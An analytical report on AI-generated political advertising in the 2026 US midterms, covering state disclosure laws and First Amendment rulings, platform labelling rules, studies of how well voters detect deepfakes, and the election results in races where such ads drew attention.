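Paxton could also have argued that neither law could apply to a Senate campaign, because the Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have often read that clause narrowly, as covering campaign finance and leaving states free to punish fraud. An AI disclaimer resembles the "paid for by" notice that federal law already governs, but like a fraud law, it is meant to prevent deception.

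Louisiana avoided the problem by excluding federal candidates from its June 2026 labelling law. A sponsor there can face two years in prison for leaving the warning off a deceptive ad about a candidate for governor, but the same ad about a candidate for Congress needs no warning. Other states have left the question open. In Wisconsin, an Eau Claire resident filed an ethics complaint accusing Representative Derrick Van Orden of breaking the state's AI-disclosure law with an image of Rebecca Cooke, the Democratic challenger, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026).

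The uncertainty matters because so much of the advertising was for Congress. A cautious sponsor might still follow state law. Front Line Action put written and spoken disclaimers on its ad in Michigan, which has a labelling law, while the Senate Leadership Fund put none on its ad in Georgia, which did not require one. But two ads can't establish a pattern, and the NRSC labelled its Talarico video although no Texas law required it to.

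### Complaints in 2026

People did try to use the state laws during the campaign, often against cheap still pictures rather than expensive television ads. In Washington, Democrats demanded that a Republican-backed group withdraw a mailer showing state Senate candidate Michael Shepard burning someone's pants (Santos, 2026, *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law*). The picture was a pun about taxes, based on the mailer's headline that Shepard would "burn a hole in your pocket".

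In Multnomah County, Oregon, someone complained about a campaign photo that opponents had allegedly altered with AI. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) called the case another possible test of a new state law. The two reports appeared on October 21 and 22. Both states vote by mail, so many residents already had their ballots by then, and even a quick ruling would have come too late for some.

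Several ads tested Michigan's law earlier in the year. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*, mentions ads showing a fist fight between candidates and a possible attack by tractor. New York Democrats had filed their complaint against Blakeman with the state Board of Elections by August, but Goldin still called it an allegation in late September. None of the reports on these disputes mentions a fine or a conviction.

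The Montana case went furthest. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican lawmaker, sent mailers with real photos of three candidates, altered to add pride flags and pronoun buttons. The committee accused the candidates of promoting a "woke agenda" with taxpayers' money, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Two of the candidates, Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices. Bartel and the committee sued to block Montana's AI law.

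The commissioner moved to drop the complaints just before a court hearing on August 21. The committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute announced this in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* and accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling. Judge Susan Watters still issued a ruling in September, in the committee's favor, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

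The mailers show why some voters would want a disclaimer. Few people would believe that Shepard sets fire to trousers, but a voter could easily have believed the altered photos, because politicians do hold pride flags and wear buttons, and the photos were otherwise real.

### The California, Hawaii and Minnesota cases

The Montana ruling followed similar decisions elsewhere. In July 2024, the online satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign video, labelled as a parody, in which an AI-generated voice resembling Kamala Harris's called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and signed two laws on election deepfakes that September. Kohls sued the state within minutes of the signing.

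California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deepfakes of candidates after users reported them. Judge John Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The ruling relied on Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' responsibility for what users post. On August 29, Mendez ruled against AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election material itself and required parodies to carry a large label. California appealed in September, and the two sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

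California kept a narrower law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to put a disclaimer on ads they generate or substantially alter with AI. Kohls's lawsuit didn't challenge it.

In Hawaii, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and social media user Dawn O'Brien challenged the state's law before it could take effect for the 2026 campaign. O'Brien wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Trump endorsing the Democratic governor, Josh Green. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on January 30, permanently barred the state from enforcing the law.

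Minnesota's ban has survived so far because the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Elon Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The appeals court ruled in February 2026 that the ban didn't cover Kohls's labelled parodies, so Kohls had no standing to sue. Franson had standing, but she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for, so the court refused to block it while the case continued.

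In their petition in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the law's test is how realistic a video looks, and that Kohls's "parody" label was in the video's title, not in the video. The criticism is fair because the title is lost when someone copies the file. The court denied a rehearing. By then X Corp., which owns the platform X, was also challenging the law. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, a judge held that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim because it had shown no sign of spreading deepfakes to influence an election.

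### The First Amendment argument

The argument against the laws starts with the First Amendment, which protects false speech unless it falls under a recognised exception, such as defamation or fraud. The Supreme Court refused in 2012 to treat all false statements as unprotected. Supporters of deepfake laws can reply that a fabricated confession is often defamation. Hawaii made a similar argument, but the court reviewing its law found that the law went further. Defamation generally requires harm to someone's reputation, whereas Hawaii punished people for recklessly creating a risk of harm.

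The next premise is that a law targeting messages about candidates regulates speech by its subject. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to such laws, which means the state must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Hawaii conceded that its law regulated speech by subject.

A state has a stronger defense if its law only requires a label. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld federal disclaimers naming an ad's sponsor under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, even as it freed corporations and unions to spend on elections. The Hawaii court instead relied on an appeals court ruling that applied strict scrutiny even to pure transparency measures that compel noncommercial speech. But a short AI notice on a paid campaign ad looks much more like a "paid for by" line than like Hawaii's rule, which also covered a private message to one person.

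Based partly on evidence from the state's experts, the Hawaii court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. It ruled against the law because it thought the state could protect them with less interference in speech.

The court said Hawaii could instead answer fakes with accurate information, teach people to recognise them, or enforce its existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too fast and leave too strong an impression for later corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert said the same was true of written misinformation.

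The weakest premise in the case against the laws is that corrections, education and defamation suits are adequate alternatives. Corrections may never reach the people who saw a fake, as with Collins's Ossoff video. Education takes years, and a defamation suit won't end before election day. But the state must prove that the alternatives are inadequate, and states have sometimes done this badly. Minnesota's attorney general submitted declarations from two experts who said that free speech could not counter deepfakes. The judge excluded one declaration because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

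Opponents also argue that compulsory labels ruin satire. Mendez wrote that a required disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the Hawaii court quoted the phrase with approval. The argument was persuasive against the Hawaii and California laws because the labels they required were so large. Hawaii's had to stay on screen for the entire video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Kohls's lawyers said that California's would not fit on his videos. The argument is less persuasive against a modest label, since Paxton's dancing ad and the Massie "throuple" ad both carried AI disclaimers and were still recognisable as jokes.

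The last objection is that vague laws let officials punish their critics. The Hawaii court expected enforcement to favour one side even if the wording was neutral, because no candidate would sue over a fake that helped them. In Montana, the judge was concerned that the wording itself discriminated by viewpoint, meaning that the law treated speech differently depending on the side it took. Manney (2026) writes in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* that the state "wrote criticism into the offense". A legislature could fix this by also covering flattering fakes, such as an AI-generated crowd of supporters.

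The lack of an exemption for satire, which Wiley blames for the defeats of the California and Hawaii laws, only partly explains the Hawaii ruling. The court also objected to that law's vague standards, special treatment for broadcasters and reach into private messages, so an exemption alone would not have saved it. A law confined to paid ads that realistically depict real people, with a small label and no prison sentence, would have a much better chance of surviving in court, but it would leave most of the AI-generated scenery on the Wesleyan list unlabelled.

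### What Meta, Google and X required

Private companies can require labels without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment restricts only the government. Google announced in 2023 that election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content that realistically depicts people or events. Meta introduced a similar rule for political ads in January 2024. Both companies exempted minor edits, such as cropping or colour correction. According to Wiley's June 2026 alert, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube still had disclosure rules specifically for political ads.

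These rules rely largely on advertisers to declare their use of AI, and they don't apply to broadcast television. A platform's label also may not be part of the video. YouTube labels the cartoon of baby Jasmine Crockett "Altered or synthetic content," which, according to The Texas Tribune, means that someone significantly edited or digitally generated the sound or visuals. The label appears alongside the video, so a copy posted elsewhere would lack it.

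X's policy banned misleading media that could cause harm, but it did not require a label on every AI-generated political ad. Klobuchar said in 2024 that the Harris parody broke that policy. Musk, who owns the platform, had shared the video without its parody label, which suggests that the company was unlikely to enforce the policy strictly.

### How readable the disclaimers were

Some of the 27 percent of ads with a disclaimer had one that few viewers could have read. Wesleyan recorded whether each ad had a disclaimer, but its published rates don't separate clear disclaimers from faint ones. Hawaii's rejected standard was too demanding for satirists, but it is useful for comparing disclaimers.

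The NRSC's Talarico video came closest to meeting the duration requirement, but its tiny, fading notice would have failed the size requirement. "King James" and Paxton's dancing ad would have failed the duration requirement because their disclaimers came late. Kat Wall's parody of Angelia Orr would have failed it too, because it mentioned AI only in its last line, although Wall's spokesperson listed clear disclosure among the campaign's "safeguards".

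If research is right that labels make people less likely to believe misleading images, sponsors have an obvious reason to make their disclaimers small. A voluntary disclaimer can still help a sponsor answer accusations of deception, and one that nobody reads barely weakens the ad. States that require labels therefore need to specify their size and duration, but each added detail also gives courts more compelled speech to object to.

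### Proposals for the next election

Some of the pressure for a common rule comes from the campaign industry, which has to check a different law in each state. Three weeks before the vote, Greenwood (2026) argued in *The AI Election Ad Surge* for a "common transparency baseline", on the grounds that campaigns were producing more versions of their ads for more screens than ever. Matthew Shapanka of the law firm Covington writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that, without federal rules or agreement among the states, campaigns must work with outdated rules "written for other problems".

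Texas is the most obvious place for a new attempt at a disclosure law. In 2025, its House passed a bill requiring disclosure in political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images, but the bill stalled in the state Senate. The legislature meets again in January 2027 and could take up the idea without changing the 30-day ban. A labelling law with no time limit, if it applied to federal races, would have covered the NRSC's video in March, the Citizens for Sanity ads in June and "King James" in September.

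Congress could remove that last doubt by passing a national rule. Democrats, who sponsored the main labelling bill, will control both chambers from January. They would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

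## Whether voters can tell, and what doubt does to real footage

Most AI-generated ads had no disclaimer, so voters usually had to judge for themselves whether the footage was real. The ads could also affect voters in other ways. A Georgian who watched Mike Collins's AI-generated video of Jon Ossoff talking might not have recognised it as fake, and might have believed its claim that Ossoff had only seen a farm on Instagram. They might also have thought less of Ossoff without believing the video, or doubted a genuine clip of him the next day.

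An ad can persuade viewers without deceiving them, or the reverse. Most viewers could see that Sherrod Brown's birthday party was invented and still come away thinking that he had been in politics too long. Someone who took the Ossoff video for a real speech might already have decided how to vote. Experiments on recognising fakes therefore don't measure how much fakes persuade people.

### How well people recognise current AI video

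The test closest to the fake speeches of 2026, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), used five-second clips of one person talking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. The team made the fake clips with seven recent video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, each judged 30 muted clips, half of them fake. The team estimates that about 118 took part.

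The volunteers recognised 52.6 percent of the new fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two older collections. They also mistook 24 percent of the real clips in the new collection for fakes.

Volunteers in the study by Shykula and colleagues called fake clips fake more than twice as often as real ones. People who couldn't tell the difference would have called both fake equally often. The researchers are therefore too pessimistic when they describe 52.6 percent as barely above chance and write in their subtitle that "we cannot tell fake from real anymore".

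The volunteers recognised 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, 47.5 percent of those from Veo 3.1, and only 25.2 percent of those that LTX 2.3 had made by animating a frame from a real video. They mistook real clips for AI-generated ones at almost exactly the same rate as they recognised the LTX clips, so they couldn't distinguish the LTX clips from real footage. Collins's campaign animated a real photograph of Ossoff in a similar way, though its video was longer and had sound.

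In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of natural, historical and film-like scenes. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 60 percent of the time. They recognised 43 percent of the clips that Veo 3 had generated from written descriptions, but also called 36 percent of the real clips AI. The seven-point gap is small and rests on only six Veo clips.

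Their participants recognised 79 percent of the animated still pictures, the type that fooled the DF26 volunteers most often. The difference probably comes from the software and the choice of clips, so neither figure can be generalised much to other animated pictures. Smaller changes to real footage can also be hard to see. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 75.3 percent of clips correctly overall, but had more trouble with subtle edits than with obvious changes of style.

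None of these experiments used campaign ads, which offer more clues because they usually have sound, last longer than five seconds and show someone whose opinions the viewer may know. The event shown can also be a clue. In an experiment described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 89 percent of participants recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before an election. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, said that people find a deepfake less credible the more controversial the event it shows.

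This suggests that voters would have recognised Ken Paxton's dancing ad as AI-generated more easily than the Senate Leadership Fund's ads of Ossoff in a beauty salon. Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, called the 2026 ads both "stranger" and "harder for voters to spot". Both descriptions may be accurate, but they probably apply to different ads.

### Why a perfect score on fakes can mean nothing

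In a test with 15 fake and 15 real clips, a voter who assumes every political video is fake would get all the fakes right and all the real clips wrong. The voter's 100 percent score on fakes wouldn't show an ability to spot them, because the voter would have given the same answers without watching the clips.

A better measure is the share of fakes that people call fake minus the share of real clips they call fake. A voter who calls every clip fake scores zero, as does one who believes every clip.

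The table gives this measure for the results above and for two other experiments. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged deepfakes and real videos. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) tested 632 Americans on videos about a ballot measure.

| Test | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Difference in points |
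|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 21% | 51 |
| Shykula and colleagues, all new fakes | 52.6% | 24% | 29 |
| Shykula and colleagues, real frames animated by LTX 2.3 | 25.2% | 24% | 1 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 clips | 43% | 36% | 7 |
| Amacher and colleagues | 16.4% | about 22% | -6 |

False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory, where most footage is real. Suppose a voter sees 100 political clips, five of them deepfakes, and judges them as accurately as the DF26 volunteers did. The voter would catch two or three of the deepfakes but also mistake about 23 of the 95 real clips for fakes. Only about one in ten of the clips the voter called fake would actually be fake.

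### When nobody warns the viewer

People in most detection experiments know that some clips are fake, so they look for mistakes, but voters watching television usually don't. Amacher and colleagues, at Utah Valley University, tried to reproduce the voters' situation by telling participants that the study was about how short videos affect opinions. Each person watched one video, real or AI-generated, for or against a fictional federal housing programme. The researchers revealed only afterwards that it might have been a deepfake.

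Even then, only 16.4 percent of those who had watched a deepfake identified it, while 58.7 percent thought it was real and the rest were unsure. The report doesn't give the share who mistook a real video for a deepfake, but 19.3 percent of all participants guessed "deepfake". If about half of them saw each kind of video, roughly 22 percent of those who watched a real one called it a deepfake. So participants were, if anything, slightly more suspicious of the real videos.

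The speakers were not well-known politicians, and nothing about their calm arguments on housing was absurd. The result therefore applies more to an AI-generated "ordinary voter" in an ad than to AI-generated footage of James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon.

Confidence did not help people spot deepfakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, although they were less accurate on the deepfakes. Amacher and colleagues found that people who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who weren't familiar with them at all. Among confident viewers, 58 percent misjudged the deepfakes and 16 percent got them right, almost the same as among all viewers. Confidence therefore seems to have made little difference, although Amacher and colleagues conclude that the most confident viewers were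 the most likely to be wrong.

This also makes it hard to interpret what voters say about their own experience. In October 2026, *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026) reported that 43 percent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. Only people who later found out could say so, which would make the figure too low, but some may have counted a few seconds of confusion, which would make it too high. Many people recognise the difficulty. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20 percent of adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

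### How a recognised fake can still change opinions

Amacher and colleagues asked people how they would vote on the housing measure before and after watching the video. They found no statistically significant difference between the effects of real and fake videos, and concluded that deepfakes influenced opinion "just as effectively as real media". But they measured how much each person's answer changed, not in which direction, so someone the video turned against its position counted the same as someone it persuaded. The study also had no comparison group that watched no video, and some people would probably have changed their answers a little without one.

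There is better evidence that a fake can hurt a politician even when viewers doubt it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the results of a study by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues, who recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Some of the Americans watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and some of the Dutch participants watched one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

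Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but still rated both politicians lower after watching them. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician. Fact-checks made viewers believe the videos even less but did not restore the politicians' ratings.

The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, which limits what a single deepfake can do. But a campaign can pay to show an ad again, and a second viewing deepened the damage among the Americans. A brief fall in someone's opinion of a candidate also may not change their vote. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the 2026 ads did not sway voters.

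In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told people outright that a video was fake. In two experiments, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official appeared to confess in a bar to taking a bribe. In another, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky also put the specific warning on real footage of actors performing the same scripts.

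The table shows how many participants in the later two experiments judged the person guilty because of the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | "This video is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real footage of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Real footage of the influencer | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

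The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the deepfake. Some of them didn't believe the warning. But in the earliest experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. When noise covered the confession, only 12 percent of viewers reached that conclusion from the video.

These figures probably overstate what would happen with a real candidate. Carter doesn't exist, so participants could only answer within the story, much as film audiences judge a character guilty while knowing an actor is playing the part. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this problem. Texas voters, by contrast, had other sources of information about Talarico.

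### What AI disclaimers change

There is some evidence that an AI disclaimer can make viewers doubt the ad's message, think less of its sponsor, and trust other ads more because they have no disclaimer.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Participants thought the article less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had little other effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95 percent of participants believed the label they saw, but policy messages with an AI label were about as persuasive as those without one.

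Both experiments used written text, and an argument for a policy can be equally good whoever wrote it. But a confession gives people a reason to condemn someone only if that person really made it, so an AI disclaimer should matter more on a deepfake than on a policy argument. The large but incomplete reductions that Clark and Lewandowsky found are consistent with this.

The evidence that disclaimers hurt the sponsor comes from experiments with ads for invented candidates. For *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Marketplace interviewed Scott Brennen, whose team at New York University ran one of them. The disclaimers made people think slightly less of the candidate who ran the ad, even when the use of AI was harmless. When attack ads had a disclaimer, participants found the target more trustworthy and appealing than the attacker.

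The AAPC Foundation tested a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promoted himself and criticised his opponent. One version used no AI, while another used the same script but gave the candidate an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some participants saw a disclaimer saying AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and all recorded their reactions from moment to moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad made without AI.

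That result supports the consultants' complaint that broad labelling laws penalise harmless uses of AI. But the foundation is part of an industry that has to follow those laws, and "manipulated" is a loaded word. An "AI-generated background" notice might have hurt the sponsor much less. Viewers who knew less about technology lost more trust.

Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, while many viewers didn't notice those in small type. AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* describes tests of the disclaimer's presence, size and wording, but doesn't mention how long it stayed on screen. The moment-by-moment reactions still suggest that timing matters. If people become more sceptical when a disclaimer appears, they will be less sceptical during the first 20 seconds of Paxton's "King James" ad, which shows its disclaimer only after that.

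Small type could greatly weaken a disclaimer. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning cut the share who judged the official guilty from 86.5 to 47.1 percent, a fall of 39 points. If the warning were in type so small that only a quarter of viewers noticed it, the average fall would be roughly ten points. A voluntary notice like the one Hany Farid missed when he first watched the NRSC's Talarico video may therefore do little to protect viewers.

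Disclaimers on some ads could also make the others look more genuine. Psychologists have found that when only some items carry an accuracy warning, people consider the rest more credible. This is called the implied truth effect, and it persists even after researchers explain how they chose which items to label, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

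A voter who had seen the notice on Paxton's dancing ad could reasonably have assumed that the salon ads would have had one if they were fake. No experiment has yet tested whether AI disclaimers on campaign ads have this effect, and it may be weaker for viewers who rarely notice the disclaimers.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that deepfakes could also help people escape blame for what genuine recordings show. They called this benefit the liar's dividend. A politician caught on camera can say that the footage is AI-made, and the excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns how good fakes are. The politician doesn't have to prove it, because supporters need only a reason to dismiss the recording and everyone else may conclude that they can't know whether it's real.

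*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises five experiments that tested this argument with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal over something a politician had said, or watched the footage. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. In some of these statements, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true; in others, the politician blamed political opponents.

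The false claims were effective against written reports. In one experiment, about 44 percent of participants opposed the politician when the politician did not respond, compared with 32 to 34 percent after a false claim. Politicians even gained some support from members of the other party.

The claims produced no clear gain in support in three of the four tests against video. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the same approach against written reports.

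These results are reassuring about video but may be out of date. The video tests took place in 2021 and 2022, before campaigns could use Veo 3 or Sora 2. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent by November 2022. If people trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, they probably have less reason to trust it now.

Clark and Lewandowsky more recently tested false warnings on real footage. The warning cut the share of participants who judged the official guilty from 89.7 to 65.8 percent, but it cut the share for the influencer by only four points. The groups were small, with 38 to 60 people in each. The warning also seemed to come from a social media platform, and voters would probably trust it more than a denial from the politician in the video.

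Supporters may dismiss real footage as fake without any prompting. In the experiment that WashU describes, partisans were more likely to call authentic footage fake when it made their own party's leaders look bad. Politics can also matter more than technical clues when people judge an actual deepfake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a news presenter's post of an AI-generated recording of Sudan's military leader. People generally distrusted the post, mostly because it contradicted their political views, and only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI.

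No clear case has emerged of a 2026 candidate dismissing genuine footage of themselves as AI. The nearest American example came before the midterm campaign and involved Trump, who wasn't a candidate. In September 2025, he said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI, after his own team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press headline cited in *CivicBench* (2026). The complaint about the Bridget Brink ad in Michigan also alleged AI use without good evidence, but it was about an opponent's ad, not an excuse for something Brink had done.

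One reason may be that the excuse is risky when a speech or debate has many witnesses and several recordings. Talarico had little to gain from calling his podcast remarks fake when the audio was available. The excuse is more useful against a single leaked recording, such as the audio of Abdul El-Sayed discussing Khamenei's death, and a voice clone is also easier to make than a convincing video.

Doubt can spread without anyone lying about a particular clip. Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that voters might be tempted to decide, "I'm not going to believe anything." Axios reported that Nate Persily of Stanford Law School also worried that people may care less about what is true as they consume more artificial media.

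Some experiments support these worries. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which educational warnings made people distrust all videos without helping them avoid deception. The general warning they tested themselves didn't make people more likely to think the official's video was a deepfake, but it did make them less willing to judge him guilty, even when the footage was real. But Schiff and colleagues found that a single false claim of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media. A whole campaign of such claims might have a larger effect, but nobody has measured it.

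### What voters say they will accept

In the AAPC Foundation's October survey of likely voters, 95 percent disapproved of deepfake videos that show an opponent saying things they never said, and 84 percent disapproved of using an AI voice for the campaign's own candidate. Julie Sweet of the AAPC told Greenwood that the main message from voters was "Don't use AI to deceive me or dupe me or other people."

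Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that 85 percent of Americans thought AI-generated political content was likely or very likely to spread misleading information about the elections. Marist Poll surveyed 1,591 adults from March 2 to 4, before most of the year's best-known deepfakes appeared.

Voters' answers depend on which use of AI the question describes. In a poll by FIRE, a free speech group, two-thirds of voters said it was unacceptable to make a realistic ad showing a candidate at an event they never attended. That is well below 95 percent, perhaps because faking a candidate's words seems worse than faking their attendance at an event. In the same poll, 43 percent wanted campaigns' use of AI treated the same as older editing tools. Voters were also divided about uses they can't see. In a Rainey Center poll reported in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact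 check*, 43 percent accepted campaigns' use of AI to analyse voter data.

None of these polls measures how much the ads influence people. Voters can hold the use of AI against a sponsor only if they notice it, and in Amacher and colleagues' experiment few did. A voter who notices can disapprove of the sponsor and still think less of the target, as the people who recognized the Pelosi deepfake as fake did. For example, someone might think the NRSC's video of Talarico was unfair and still be put off by the old posts it quoted.

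The polls don't prove that the ads backfired, either. FiftyPlusOne suggested in June that a deepfake of Talarico singing about transgender children might make voters more sceptical that he held such views. The AAPC Foundation's experimental results suggest this is possible if voters see a clear disclaimer. But PolitiFact's account of the Citizens for Sanity ads mentions no disclaimer, so those results may have little relevance to the people who saw them. A better test would randomly assign Texans to watch the song with a disclaimer, the song without one, or an unrelated ad, and then measure their opinions of Talarico and the sponsor.

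## What the results and the post-election debate say about the ads' effect

Republican sponsors paid for most of the AI-generated ads in 2026, and Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress. That doesn't prove the ads failed, because election results don't let researchers compare the votes of people who saw an ad with those of similar people who didn't. The results do put some limits on how large the ads' effect could have been.

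### How people explained the Democratic victory

Early explanations of the results mostly had nothing to do with AI. Axios analyzed candidates' ads and attributed most of what it called the Democrats' "midterm tsunami" to affordability and health care, according to Political Wire's *2026 Midterm Ads Offer Clues to 2028 Strategies* (2026). In October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found that the cost of living and taxes were the top issues in federal races. But counting topics doesn't show what won candidates votes.

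*The End of an Era* (2026), a commentary on electoral-vote.com, blamed Trump and argued that voters didn't want more of the same. Talarico said the Democratic sweep went beyond party lines, according to ABC News' *Texas Democrat James Talarico speaks out after projected win against Paxton* (2026).

On election day, *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect* (Kight, 2026) reported which ads had impressed party strategists. Several Republicans named a series attacking Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas over lawsuits against patients with overdue medical bills. Strategists in both parties named an ad about Pete Ricketts, who as governor of Nebraska had voted to pardon a man convicted of rape. Kight discussed the AI-generated ads against Talarico and El-Sayed separately, as a new development that operatives were still dealing with.

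The ads that strategists admired most were about things the candidates had actually done. Marshall was worried enough to release a reply he directed himself, against his team's advice. But strategists' admiration is weak evidence of the ads' effect on voters, and Ricketts was expected to win anyway.

### Results in races with prominent AI-generated ads

The table lists contests from 2025 and 2026 in which AI-generated ads or videos drew wide attention.

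| Contest | Who used AI | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey governor, Republican primary, 2025 | Bill Spadea | Jack Ciattarelli, the target |
| Virginia lieutenant governor, 2025 | John Reid | Ghazala Hashmi, the target |
| New York City mayor, 2025 | Andrew Cuomo | Zohran Mamdani, the target |
| Texas Senate, Republican runoff, 2026 | Ken Paxton and John Cornyn | Paxton |
| Texas Senate, general election, 2026 | The NRSC, Citizens for Sanity and Paxton | James Talarico, the target |
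| Michigan Senate, general election, 2026 | Front Line Action | Abdul El-Sayed, the target |

The target won five of the six contests. In the other, both finalists had used AI against each other, so the winner was both a user and a target. Jackson reported in July that candidates who embraced AI content had seen mixed results, which was a fair description of the primaries.

This is a poor record for the sponsors, but the list is short, and press coverage largely determined which contests are on it. The sponsors would probably have lost several of them anyway. Ciattarelli had Trump's endorsement in a Republican primary, and Hashmi and Mamdani were Democrats running in places that usually vote for Democrats.

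Democratic gains in 2026 went well beyond the races known for AI ads. CBS News' *Where Democrats won big in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists pivotal victories in South Carolina and Georgia as well as Texas and Michigan. On November 5, electoral-vote.com's map gave Democrats 54 Senate seats, up from 47 before the election, with Mississippi and Alaska undecided.

Before the results came in, the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive elections are, considered the Senate races in seven states close, according to News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026). Republicans held six of those seats, including Alaska's. So even if Democrats won the other five Republican-held seats, at least two of their gains came from outside those seven states.

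House Republicans' campaign chair, Richard Hudson, lost a North Carolina district that leaned Republican by eight points. A swing large enough to defeat him would have hurt Republican candidates whether or not their side used AI.

### Why losing a race doesn't show that an ad failed

Sponsors spend most where they think the result is in doubt, and a candidate who is behind has more reason to try something risky. Cuomo had already lost the Democratic primary when his campaign made its AI-generated ads for the general election. Paxton released "King James" when polls showed him tied or slightly behind. If struggling campaigns are more likely to use AI, campaigns that use it will lose more often even if the ads help them.

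The ads also ran alongside many others. In the two weeks to October 11, sponsors spent $96.27 million on the Texas Senate race, and 27 percent of that supported Talarico, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The Republican side therefore spent about $70 million to the Democrats' $26 million, and lost by 12 points. The loss is no stronger evidence that Paxton's AI-generated ads were useless than that the conventional Republican ads were.

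Paxton's campaign spent only about $670,000 of the $70 million on its own ads in those two weeks. Talarico's campaign spent $16.57 million, and outside groups on both sides spent $74.08 million. "King James" got national press coverage, but unless others also paid to air it, it could only have been a tiny part of the advertising Texans saw in those two weeks.

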